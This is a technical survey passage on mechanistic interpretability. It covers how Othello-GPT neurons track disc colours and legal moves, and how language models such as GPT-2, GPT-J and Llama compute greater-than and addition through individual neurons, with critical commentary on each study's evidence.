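The network computes which squares are occupied fairly directly. For each square, layer 0 has a neuron that activates when a move has just been played there. Attention heads bring in the earlier moves, with one head for the previous move and another for the move before that. The colour of each piece is harder to compute because later moves can flip it.

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a working note behind the 2024 account, follows the square C4 through one game. After layer 0, a linear probe gave C4 about equal chances of being mine or theirs. After layer 1, the probe correctly classified C4 as theirs. Most of the change came from layer 1's MLP, and neuron L1N421 alone contributed about 37% of it.

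This neuron's output weights push B4, C4 and D4 toward "theirs". The neuron is active when a player has just moved to A4, the top-edge square in the same column. A move there often flips discs in that column. It is then the other player's turn, and from that player's perspective the flipped discs belong to the opponent, so they count as "theirs".

However, a move to A4 can also flip discs along the top row or a diagonal and leave the column alone. The note compares the neuron's activity with the board in 50 games:

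| B4 and C4 after the move to A4 | Games | L1N421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both theirs | 37 | Active, and right |
| At least one mine, neither blank | 7 | Active, but wrong |
| At least one blank | 6 | Silent |

The six silent cases suggested a fuller rule: if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. D4 needs no check because it is one of the four centre squares that hold discs from the start. The rule ignores the colours of the discs, which explains the seven errors. In all seven games, the probe's reading was right by layer 4, so other components must have corrected the mistake.

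The note also traces how L1N421's activation depends on whether B4 is occupied. When another neuron, L0N377, is active, it strongly lowers L1N421's input. If B4 has already been played, three attention heads in layer 0 carry a negative signal from that move to the current position, which keeps L0N377 inactive and allows L1N421 to activate. If B4 is blank, that signal is missing, so L0N377 activates and L1N421 stays off. This accounts for five of the six cases where L1N421 was silent. In the sixth, C4 was the blank square, and the note doesn't trace how the network detects that.

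This account of L1N421 is detailed but covers only a small part of the computation. Signals that a player has just played A4 supply about 60% of the neuron's input, and the neuron supplies 37% of the change at C4, so the simple rule explains 20% to 25% of one change in one game. The six exceptions that suggested the full rule came from the same 50 games that support it. The evidence consists of weights and contributions, and the note reports no ablation of the neuron.

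*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a similar step that does depend on colour. It uses *dictionary learning*, a technique that re-expresses a layer's activity as many rarely active features. In an Othello model, heads in layer 0 bring in the colours of discs, and the MLP in layer 1 combines them with an AND to detect that a disc between two others has flipped.

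### Neurons that detect legal moves

On the second problem, the four researchers tested the idea behind L5N1393 on a large scale. A pattern here is a line of squares that makes a move legal, such as "C0 blank, D1 theirs, E2 mine". They treated each neuron as a detector that is on when its activation passes a threshold, and scored it with the F1 score. This combines precision, the share of detections that are right, with recall, the share of cases that the detector catches:

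$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

If a neuron is active only when its pattern is present, but is inactive in half the cases where the pattern appears, it has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Since a neuron may cover several patterns that make the same move legal, the researchers checked whether it was active whenever any pattern in its group was present. They found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99 over 60,000 positions.

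Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of all patterns at that standard, and 90.6% when the researchers accepted an F1 above 0.9. They counted 1,036 patterns, but 76 of these are for moves to the four centre squares, which are never playable, leaving 960 for playable moves. If the percentages refer to the larger total, the neurons covered about 81% and 98% of the patterns for playable moves.

Ablating such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 percentage points on average and raised that of each other square by about 0.03 points. In a position with ten legal moves, each move has a probability near 10% before ablation, so one neuron accounts for a noticeable part of the prediction but far from all of it.

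In layer 7 the effect reversed, and ablating a pattern neuron raised the move's probability by 15 points on average, so these neurons suppress legal moves. The researchers suggest that this comes from the training games, in which every legal move was equally likely. If earlier layers make one legal move too likely, a neuron that detects its pattern can lower its probability to match the others.

Some neurons' activation depended mostly on how many moves the players had made and followed no pattern on the board. The researchers call them clock neurons and think they help with rough expectations, such as corners becoming playable only later in the game.

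### Is a list of local rules an algorithm?

Commenters on the 2024 account questioned whether "heuristics" and "algorithm" are alternatives. One pointed out that a general procedure for flips needs the colours of the discs before the move, which depend on all the earlier flips. The network computes the boards for all moves in parallel, so the finished board for the previous move exists only in a later layer, too late for the early layers working on the current move. Eight layers may not be able to do much better than applying rules that are probably right and correcting errors later.

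Another commenter compared the network to a compiled program. A programmer would check for legal moves with nested loops over squares and directions, but the processor would run these as a long series of local checks. If a short description generates all the checks, they are still an algorithm, run in parallel.

The two halves of Othello-GPT look different by this standard. The pattern neurons cover most of the cases that such loops would produce. L1N421's rule fits the idea less well because it ignores colour and, according to the four researchers, doesn't apply to the corresponding squares elsewhere on the board.

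### From a neuron to a rule

Testing neurons against known patterns finds only what researchers thought to look for. Two of the four researchers later joined Singh and colleagues, whose 2025 method starts from the neuron's activity instead. Palumbo and colleagues had already used decision trees to describe the neurons of the 2-SAT network, where, as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) reports, trees with more than four end points were hardly better than smaller ones. Singh and colleagues applied trees to every MLP neuron in Othello-GPT:

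1. Run the network on 6,000 games. At each position, record every neuron's activation along with yes-or-no facts about the board, such as whether a square is empty, holds a disc of the player to move, or has just flipped.
2. For each neuron, fit a regression tree at most four questions deep. The algorithm chooses the questions as it did for 2-SAT, but the tree predicts the average activation of each group instead of whether the neuron is active.
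3. Keep the branches that end in a high average. Each branch is a list of conditions joined by AND, and joining the branches with OR gives a readable rule for the neuron.
4. To find the neurons for a given pattern, enter the pattern and list every neuron whose rule it makes true.

They chose 6,000 games after trying between 60 and 30,000. Beyond about 6,000, more games hardly increased the number of neurons the trees could describe.

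The following made-up example shows how this works for a neuron that detects two patterns for C0. It is active, with activation 2, when C0 is empty and the opponent's discs on the diagonal end in a disc of the player to move, either at E2 or at F3. Otherwise it is 0. In 1,000 positions, the tree might find these groups:

| Answers along the branch | Positions | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| C0 occupied | 500 | 0 |
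| C0 empty, D1 not theirs | 300 | 0 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine | 60 | 2 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 not mine, F3 mine | 40 | 1.5 |
| C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 not mine, F3 not mine | 100 | 0 |

The third and fourth branches have high averages, so the rule is (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 mine) OR (C0 empty AND D1 theirs AND E2 not mine AND F3 mine). A search for "C0 empty, D1 theirs, E2 mine" would return this neuron.

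The second half of the rule isn't quite right, because "E2 not mine" includes positions where E2 is empty, which breaks the line. E2 is empty in ten of the 40 positions, and those ten pull the average down to 1.5. An exact tree of the same depth exists, with "E2 theirs" as its third question, but the algorithm picks whichever question helps most at each step, and "E2 mine" separates the activations better at that point. A pattern that flips three discs would be even harder to capture, because it involves five squares and the tree is limited to four questions.

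The tree in the table explains 91% of the variance in the neuron's activation. If it stopped after three questions, it would miss the F3 pattern and so describe only 60 of the 90 positions where the neuron is active, but it would still explain 71% of the variance.

### How many neurons have a rule

This matters for the main result because Singh and colleagues counted a neuron as well described if its tree explained more than 70% of the variance. In layer 5, 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%) passed. As the example shows, a neuron can pass even if its rule misses a third of the cases in which it is active. Still, 70% is hard to reach with a tree that asks at most four questions about a board of 64 squares, and random activity would fall far below it.

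*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) reports that the neurons Singh and colleagues found for trapping discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. This matches the location of the 2024 pattern neurons, though the two studies share two researchers and examined the same kind of network.

Singh and colleagues suggest that the other 55% of layer 5 neurons take part in computations that are spread over many neurons or don't follow rules. Some of them may also follow rules that four questions can't express, or depend on a gradual quantity such as the move number, which yes-or-no facts capture poorly.

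A tree describes when a neuron is active but not what it writes. Singh and colleagues ranked neurons for the fact "G2 has just flipped" in two ways, first by their trees and then by comparing their output weights with the probe direction for G2. Of the four neurons with the best trees, two write that G2 is "theirs", and the other two have different functions related to G2. A neuron can therefore detect a flip very well without helping to record it in the network's internal representation of the board.

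### An ablation with a control

To test whether the network uses these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose a square and two three-square patterns that make a move there legal. One pattern ran diagonally toward the middle of the board, the other along a row or column, and both were equally far from the four centre squares. They picked one pattern at random as the target and kept the other as a control. They then set the neurons matching the target pattern to zero and compared how well the network still predicted the move along each pattern. Zero is a reasonable replacement because a neuron for a specific pattern is off in most positions.

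For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases with the target pattern and 0.76% with the control. Overall, the damage was an estimated 5 to 10 times as strong along the target patterns as with the control.

The 7.7% looks small partly because the threshold is strict. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, the logit for D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05. If the other logits stay the same, that cuts the probability to little more than 1% of what it was, so even this large drop wouldn't meet the threshold. They also counted the prediction as accurate, because D1 remained among the network's top eight predictions in a position with eight legal moves.

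The difference between the two patterns matters more than either number alone. If the trees had picked out neurons that are merely active alongside the pattern, or if zeroing any such group damaged the network generally, predictions of the control moves should have worsened about as much. They worsened a tenth as often, so the neurons contribute specifically to the moves that their rules describe.

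The result doesn't explain why the move survived, by this measure, in the other 92% of cases. One possible reason is that a square can be legal along more than one line, in which case removing one pattern shouldn't matter. The search may also miss neurons that respond to the pattern but are poorly described by their trees. Other neurons may also compensate. For example, the layer 7 neurons that suppress legal moves may suppress a move less when its logit falls, as Nanda saw with C0.

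A second copy of the board is a less likely reason. Singh and colleagues trained a probe that read the squares from the residual stream after layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy, then removed the directions it used. A new probe trained on what was left got only 33% right, no better than guessing among the three states. If there is a backup, it is probably in how the model computes moves from the board, or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

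### Flips that the rules didn't reproduce

A bachelor's thesis on Othello-GPT, written up in 2025, produced evidence against the idea that single neurons hold the rules for flipping discs. It started from a neuron, L1N1411, that seemed to support the idea. This neuron appears to be active when a player plays H7, G6 or F5 and flips the discs on the diagonal up to C2. In one game, it was responsible for the network marking D3 as flipped. The student could read this from the weights using a probe that Nanda and colleagues had trained to detect which discs the latest move flipped. By layer 5, that probe reached an F1 of about 0.97.

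The student then defined a family of such rules, each with a direction, a number of flipped discs and the square where the line ends. A neuron counted as following a rule if its average activation over 10,000 games was at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. For each move, the student kept only the neurons whose rules applied and set the others in the layer to their average activations. If the idea was right, the remaining neurons and the full layer should have marked the same discs as flipped.

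They did no better than a baseline in which the student replaced every neuron by its average, except in later layers, where so many neurons counted as following some rule that the test removed few of them. The student considered this mild evidence against readable rules in single neurons, but noted that there might be a bug, since only one example had been checked thoroughly.

"Mild" seems right, because the experiment tests a demanding version of the idea. The family contains only rules that describe flips correctly, with the right colours, whereas L1N421 ignores colour and is sometimes wrong. The test also switches off any neurons that correct such errors. The failure does count against the hope that one can find neurons matching the official rules of Othello and add them up to get the board. It also shows that a few convincing examples prove little, since L1N1411 itself passed the test.

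The student had more success explaining attention. Many heads attend only to one player's moves, with weights that hardly change from game to game. The student proposes that these heads copy each disc's colour from the boards that the previous layer computed for earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the disc. This weighted average can correct errors. If the network had D3 wrong at the last move but recorded its flip three moves ago, the flip may outweigh the mistake. A simplified version of this account matched the real attention layers on the colour of 82% of occupied squares, and on up to 97% for some combinations of layer, move and region of the board.

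An early layer can't look up the finished board from the previous move, but it can get around the problem the commenter raised by combining several unfinished boards. The student found that each layer's board was very accurate up to some point in the game and less accurate after that. Cao and colleagues found a related trend in the network's output, where the total probability of illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. A buildup of mistakes from approximate rules would produce late errors like these, but neither finding tests that explanation directly.

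Another of the student's results may help explain why ablation has small effects. The student removed from the last MLP's input everything that layers 1 to 6 had written at the current position, except what the attention heads of layer 7 had copied. The network's top prediction was then an illegal move 0.061% of the time, up from 0.007%. The pattern neurons' direct effect on the logits is therefore mostly unnecessary for picking a legal move. Their output could still matter through the layer 7 heads, which can read it before the removal.

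### What the trees can't capture

Singh and colleagues say their method doesn't cover mechanisms like this averaging of past boards, because such mechanisms don't follow rules and aren't located in single neurons. They also note that trees with four questions miss long chains of conditions and quantities that vary smoothly. The method assumes that the neuron is the right unit, so it would miss a feature that only a group of neurons represents together. They propose fitting trees to groups of neurons but haven't done so.

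Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, argues that the neurons are the problem, because each one mixes several features. The thesis studies a smaller, six-layer network that plays on a six-by-six board. Zhang replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a separately trained network that computes nearly the same output through thousands of features, most of them inactive at any time. The replacements hardly changed the network's accuracy. Zhang then fitted decision trees to the features, using about 700 yes-or-no facts and up to ten questions.

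In layer 0, 58.1% of the features had an F1 above 0.99. The share fell with every layer, to 1.8% in layer 5, the last. With a threshold of 0.90, 71% of the features in layer 5 passed, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the threshold.

Zhang takes the high scores as a sign that the limit Singh and colleagues ran into came largely from neurons with several meanings. The comparison is too weak to support that conclusion. An F1 score depends only on whether a feature is active, while variance explained also depends on how strongly, and Zhang's trees could use more than twice as many questions about a simpler game. A fair test would fit the same trees to the neurons and the transcoder features of one network and score both in the same way.

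Zhang found evidence of the kind of backup that Singh and colleagues' ablations suggest. In one position, zeroing nine layer-4 features about an opponent's disc raised the probability of a certain move from 0.02% to 7.37%. That move would be legal only if the disc were absent. Zeroing features about the disc in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect, possibly because later layers recovered the information.

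To find out why decision trees described some features poorly, Zhang also fitted random forests, which combine the votes of 100 trees and can capture much more complicated rules. For 13% of the transcoder features, neither a single tree nor a forest reached an F1 of 0.9. These features seem to depend on something about the game that isn't among the 700 facts and that nobody has yet identified, so larger trees wouldn't help much.

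## Arithmetic in language models: the same methods applied to single neurons

Language models learn from ordinary text, and arithmetic is a tiny part of what they do, but the answer to a problem like 226 − 68 is easy to check. Researchers could therefore use activation grids, output weights and ablation, as they had with toy transformers, to study arithmetic in networks with tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons. They again found small sets of neurons with interpretable roles, but they disagree about whether these neurons carry out one algorithm or many separate rules.

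### Later years in GPT-2

In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. They gave it sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where a sensible next token is a two-digit number above 41. Over 10,000 such sentences, the model gave later years 81.7 percentage points more probability than the other two-digit years.

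To find the parts responsible, they replaced the activations of single components with those from a copy of the sentence whose start year was 1701. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 41 then raises it for all years after 01, so the model gives more probability to wrong years. They changed a component's output only along a chosen path, for example straight to the logits, and left its effect on other components unchanged. They found that attention heads copy the start year to the last position, where the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 compare it with possible end years. When everything outside this circuit used activations from the 1701 sentence, the model kept 89.5% of its score.

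In layer 10, they repeated the swap for each neuron's direct contribution to the logits. Most neurons made almost no difference. The few that mattered each raised some years and lowered others, but none computed "greater than", and no single neuron could. A neuron's output weights are fixed, so a different start year changes how active it is but not which years it raises or lowers, while the correct cutoff moves with the start year.

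Several neurons together can produce a cutoff that moves with the start year. Suppose nine neurons have the thresholds 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90. Each is active when the last two digits of the start year are at or above its threshold, and lowers the logits of all years up to that threshold by 1. For 1741, the neurons for 10, 20, 30 and 40 are active. The year 05 loses 4, the year 35 loses 1, and every year after 40 loses nothing, so the cutoff is one year too early. For 1749, it would be nine years too early. These neurons are made up, but the real ones behave similarly. The summed contributions of the ten most important neurons in layer 10 roughly compute "greater than", and adding more neurons makes the result more precise.

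The circuit also worked on other sentences, such as one about prices ranging "from $1741 to $17". But given a sentence in which something ended in 1741 and started in 17.., GPT-2 used the same components and wrongly predicted a year after 1741. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism somewhere between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

The test doesn't transfer easily to other models. Llama-3-8B scores 0% on these sentences, according to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025), presumably because it splits a year into a three-digit token and a single digit. During training, it would rarely have had to complete a year after "17".

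Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* studied the same task using learned features instead of neurons. The researchers trained a transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and picked out the features with the most influence on the sentence about a war that began in 1711. Some of these resembled the neurons and raised large numbers. One raised years above 60 almost regardless of the start year. Others were far narrower: one had an effect only for start years from 6 to 14, and another only for 11, which looks more like a lookup table than a comparison. An unexpected feature raised even years after odd start years, and in ordinary text it was most active just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". Goodfire judged the result less clean than the account based on neurons. This may be partly because selecting features for their influence on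 a single sentence about 1711 favours those specific to 11.

### Finding the neurons that matter for a sum

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division in four language models, focusing on Llama3-8B. They used problems with operands from 0 to 300 and single-token answers, and kept only those the model solved. Llama3-8B solved 97% of the additions, but GPT-J, an older model, solved only 23%, so the results for GPT-J describe a minority of its attempts.

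They measured a neuron's importance by running the model on one problem, such as 226 − 68 =, and replacing the neuron's activation with its value on another, such as 21 + 17 =. With p for the probability of the right answer (158) and q for that of the other problem's answer (38), the effect is

$$E=\frac12\left(\frac{q_{\text{after}}}{q_{\text{before}}}+\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}}}\right)-1$$

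If the swap doubles the probability of 38 and lowers that of 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is (2 + 1.5)/2 − 1 = 0.75. A swap that changes neither probability has an effect of 0.

Swapping whole components showed that a few attention heads carry the operands and the operation to the last position. Linear probes could read the correct answer at that position from about layer 16 onward. Swapping single neurons in these later layers showed that few matter. Nikankin and colleagues kept the 200 most important neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, and set the rest to their average activations. The circuit still recovered nearly all of the model's performance, measured by how close the correct answer's logit came to the highest logit.

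For each important neuron, they then plotted its activation on a grid of the two operands and looked up which numbers its output weights raise most. Many grids had stripes, bands or blocks. The table shows four neurons from Llama3-8B.

| Type of rule | Neuron | When it applies | Numbers it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 12439 in layer 24 | Subtractions with a result from 150 to 180 | 150 to 180 |
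| Remainder | 1647 in layer 29 | Subtractions with a result divisible by 8 | 192, 384, 288 and others |
| Digit pattern | 2919 in layer 31 | Additions with a 6 as the result's tens digit | 164, 163, 464 and others |
| Identical operands | 8806 in layer 30 | Subtractions of a number from itself | 0 |

A fifth type of neuron, found in division, raises the logits of two to four unrelated answers. Some neurons depend on only one operand, for example on whether it leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Their output weights often don't favour any sensible answer, and they probably pass information to later layers.

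### How weak rules add up to an answer

Each rule in the table fits dozens or hundreds of numbers, so no rule alone identifies 158 as the answer to 226 − 68. The example below uses four made-up neurons for this problem, each with a rule of a type that Nikankin and colleagues describe, and counts how many rules each candidate answer satisfies.

| Candidate | From 150 to 180 | Tens digit 5 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Rules satisfied |
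|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| 155 | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |
| 458 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 157 | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| 168 | yes | no | yes | no | 2 |

Among the numbers from 0 to 999, only 158 satisfies all four rules, and four others satisfy three. If the rules are weak and each adds only 1 to the logit of a number that satisfies it, 158 gets a probability of 2.4%, because the 999 wrong answers share the rest. The probability rises to 69% if each rule adds 3, and to 97% if each adds 5. A model can reach that strength by having many neurons apply similar rules.

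The effect of removing a rule depends on which rule it is. At a strength of 5, the model would still answer 158 with 76% probability without the rule about the tens digit. Without the range rule, 158, 458 and 758 would be equally likely.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and their account is much like the one given of Othello-GPT's local rules the same year. They found the same kind of mechanism in all four models. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies saved during training, the rules appeared gradually and already accounted for most of the performance in the earliest copy that was good at arithmetic.

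### How many neurons follow a rule, and what breaks without them

To classify each neuron, Nikankin and colleagues listed the problems that each possible rule covers and compared them with an equal number of problems on which the neuron had its strongest effect. If more than 60% matched, they labelled the neuron with that rule, and a neuron could have several labels. This method labelled 91% of the 3,200 important neurons for each operation (200 in each of 16 layers).

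The 91% probably overstates how many neurons detect something about the result. For rules about the result, the researchers multiplied the neuron's activation by its output weight for the right answer before making the comparison. If a neuron were equally active on every subtraction and always raised the logits of the numbers from 150 to 180, the multiplication alone would give it the label "result from 150 to 180", although it detects nothing. The individual grids show that some neurons are selective, but the total doesn't separate them from neurons like this one.

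The researchers also tested the rules by ablation. For each rule, they set all of its neurons to zero and measured accuracy on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy on the covered problems fell from 95% by an average of 29 points. For most rules, it fell less on the problems the rule didn't cover. They attribute the limited drop on covered problems to rules missing some of the problems they should cover, and to other rules still supporting the right answer.

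In another test, they removed only the neurons whose rules apply to a particular problem. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules don't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero. The labels therefore predict which neurons a problem needs. However, the imagined neuron that always raises the logits of answers from 150 to 180 would also pass these tests, since removing it would mainly harm problems with answers in that range.

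Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to fail when too few rules apply, but the problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The total contribution of these neurons to the right answer differed slightly between the two groups.

Finally, they report that roughly 45% of each operation's important neurons are unique to it, which is why they analyse four separate circuits. This figure seems too high. It appears to come from a comparison in which the neurons shared by two operations made up, on average, 54% of all the neurons that either operation used. Two sets of 3,200 neurons with that much overlap would share about 2,240, or 70% of each set, leaving at most about 30% unique to one operation.

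### Symbols, words and code

A rule could also depend on how a problem is written. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested this in Llama-3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote the same calculations as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, ranked the neurons separately for each format, and kept those that ranked high in all three. The overlap was greatest among the 50 to 100 most important neurons per layer and shrank further down the ranking.

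Keeping only the shared neurons in the later layers preserved nearly all performance on addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing only the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while removing random neurons had little effect. In all these tests, the attention heads and the MLPs of the earlier layers kept working normally.

The researchers also looked for calculations that a model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer repaired more than 97% of failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of failed multiplications. Copying random neurons' activations repaired almost none.

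Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activity in a shared circuit, not from different circuits. The repair supports the claim that the circuit is shared, because the later layers evidently use these neurons in the same way in every format. It doesn't show where the error occurs, because the neurons in the successful run already carry information about the right answer. Copying their activations can therefore fix a mistake made anywhere before them, including by an attention head that retrieved the wrong number.

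There is good evidence that the same neurons do arithmetic in all three formats, but weaker evidence that each neuron keeps the same role. For addition in the 8-billion-parameter model, 53.9% of the shared neurons had exactly the same types of rule in all three formats. For subtraction, multiplication and division, the figure was between 20% and 25%, and the average over the four operations was 30.6%. This is far above chance, since shuffling the labels gave 5.2% for addition and less for the others. Many of the remaining neurons kept some of their types and changed others. However, the comparison covers only types, so a neuron that favours results ending in 8 in one format and results ending in 3 in another would count as unchanged.

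### Adding by trigonometry

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that language models add with a version of the circle algorithm known from modular addition. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so circles alone are not enough. In their account, the vector for a number *a* combines *a* itself with waves of four periods:

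$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

A line and a circle together make a helix. The wave with period 10 gives the number's last digit, while the line and the wave with period 100 give its approximate size.

To test this, they ran a model on a problem with the wrong first number and replaced that number's vector with the helix for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the right answer's logit by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the model's own vector for the right number and 3.09 for a polynomial with the same number of terms. GPT-J therefore seems to use the helix when it adds.

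According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, when GPT-J adds a and b, attention heads copy the helices that represent the two numbers to the last position, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and those of layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. The model still solved 80% of the problems when they kept only 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and set the others to their averages. They fitted the input of each of these neurons with a straight line plus waves in a, b and a + b, using 27 parameters per neuron. With the fitted inputs in place of the real ones, the model kept roughly 75% of its performance. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 depended mostly on a and b, and those in layers 19 to 27 mostly on a + b.

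Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs use the trigonometric identities for sums of angles, but they couldn't isolate this step, a gap their account shares with Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. They also found that the helix for a + b mattered less in Llama than in the other models, and they think the algorithm may be only one of several methods a model combines.

Periodic patterns in a model's representations don't show that the model computes with them. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in nearly every system it examined, including a plain list of how often each number occurs in text. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger peak at period 10 than a transformer trained on the same text, yet a linear probe on the LSTM's vectors predicted a number's last digit no better than chance. The case for trigonometric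 addition therefore rests on the interventions, not the peaks.

### Twenty-eight neurons that add in Llama

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 in the ordinary way to get 14, and only later converts 14 into February. They had expected it to add on a 12-month circle. When they copied the relevant part of the model's activity from such a question into a plain sum, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114.

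They located the adding step in the MLP of layer 18 and chose the 28 neurons (0.2% of the layer) whose output weights point strongly into the directions that carry the sum. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%. Setting all the remaining neurons in the layer to zero cut it only to 86%.

Each of the 28 neurons has a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and its output weights point toward waves of the same period. The same match between activity and output made the case for modular addition convincing. For "four hours after 18:00", each neuron contributes an arrow in the plane for its period, with a length set by its activation. For each of the periods 5, 10 and 20, the arrows add up to one that points at 2, and the arrow for period 2 points at "even". Numbers such as 2, 22 and 42 all fit these readings, so periods 50 and 100 are needed to single out 22.

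Llama's neurons are better suited to this than the ReLU neurons in the modular-addition network, because they can multiply a wave in a by a wave in b directly. Each one computes two weighted sums of its input, passes one through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the results. On the calendar questions, about 17 of the 28 neurons roughly multiply waves this way, with each weighted sum depending on a different number. In one of these neurons, one sum responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. On plain addition problems, however, both weighted sums depend on both numbers in all 28 neurons.

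### One algorithm or many rules?

Part of the disagreement is over what to call the neurons. Two of the 28 neurons handle period 2. One is active when an even and an odd number are added, and the other when both numbers are even. Nikankin and colleagues would label such neurons remainder rules. Removing both neurons moved probability from the right answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity, as one would expect from removing a rule about odd and even.

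*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also found the same types of addition feature in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that other researchers had reported as learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use waves but regard them as one part of a larger mechanism.

The two accounts differ in how the neurons work together. If the rules are independent, each neuron should favour the right answer, or at least a group of numbers that includes it. In the circle algorithm, a neuron can push toward a wrong answer as long as the sum of all neurons with its period points toward the right one. Feucht and colleagues' arrows support this kind of cooperation within a period, while the periods combine much like separate rules. The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues can't distinguish the two accounts, because removing a group of neurons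 that jointly encode the last digit would also damage the answer.

The accounts may also describe different stages of the computation. In GPT-J, the later layers mostly read a sum that earlier layers have already computed, and a neuron that reads the sum would look like a detector for "the result ends in 8". Nikankin and colleagues examined all the layers from 16 on, where both kinds of neuron would appear. A model could add with waves in the middle layers, then use many simple rules to turn the sum into a token. None of these studies tests this division directly, but it fits most of their results.

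The helix account doesn't settle how models perform the other operations. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests on multiplying by 1.5 and dividing by 5, the helix captured less of the relevant information than a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions, so it seems to miss some of the structure in how numbers are represented. The many-rules account covers all four operations but explains less about how the neurons come to detect their patterns.

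A search that wasn't specific to arithmetic also suggests that addition uses partly separate neurons from multiplication and division. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched ten million text passages for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence predictions together. They found a group of eight neurons for addition in layers 18 and 19, and a group of 42 for multiplication and division in layers 18 to 21. Without the addition group, the model was given 43 cases with 40 at the border and predicted "four" elsewhere instead of "three". Without the multiplication group, it completed "799 = 17 ×" with 43 instead of 47.

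## Language models beyond arithmetic: is the neuron the right unit?

Arithmetic is convenient to study in a language model because researchers can list the problems, know every answer and guess in advance what a useful neuron might detect. They can't do any of this with ordinary text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 127 trillion three-token inputs, so nobody can plot a neuron's activation over all of them, as Nanda and colleagues did for 12,769 pairs of numbers. There is also no list of the features a model of text should have. In Othello, researchers could check neurons against 960 known patterns and count how many they had found. With text, they can't tell whether an unexplained neuron has no clear role or has one that nobody has thought of. Many neurons also respond to several things that seem unrelated.

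### Asking GPT-4 what a neuron does

Large models have far too many neurons for people to examine by hand. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, therefore had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and then grade its own work:

1. GPT-4 sees passages of text with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes an explanation such as "years".
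2. GPT-4 sees the explanation and some text without activations, and guesses the activation at each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 if the guesses are useless.

Suppose a neuron is active on years, and GPT-4 explains it as "numbers":

| Token | In | 1987 | she | bought | 12 | eggs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
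| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Guess | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.63, so the guesses can explain 40% of the variance after rescaling (0.63² ≈ 0.40). An explanation that is only slightly too broad can therefore leave more than half the variance unexplained, and the researchers noticed that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad.

OpenAI reported in its announcement of the work that just over 1,000 neurons had an explanation scoring at least 0.8 and the vast majority scored poorly. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, had a short explanation that captured more than half the variance. Most of the well-explained neurons weren't very interesting.

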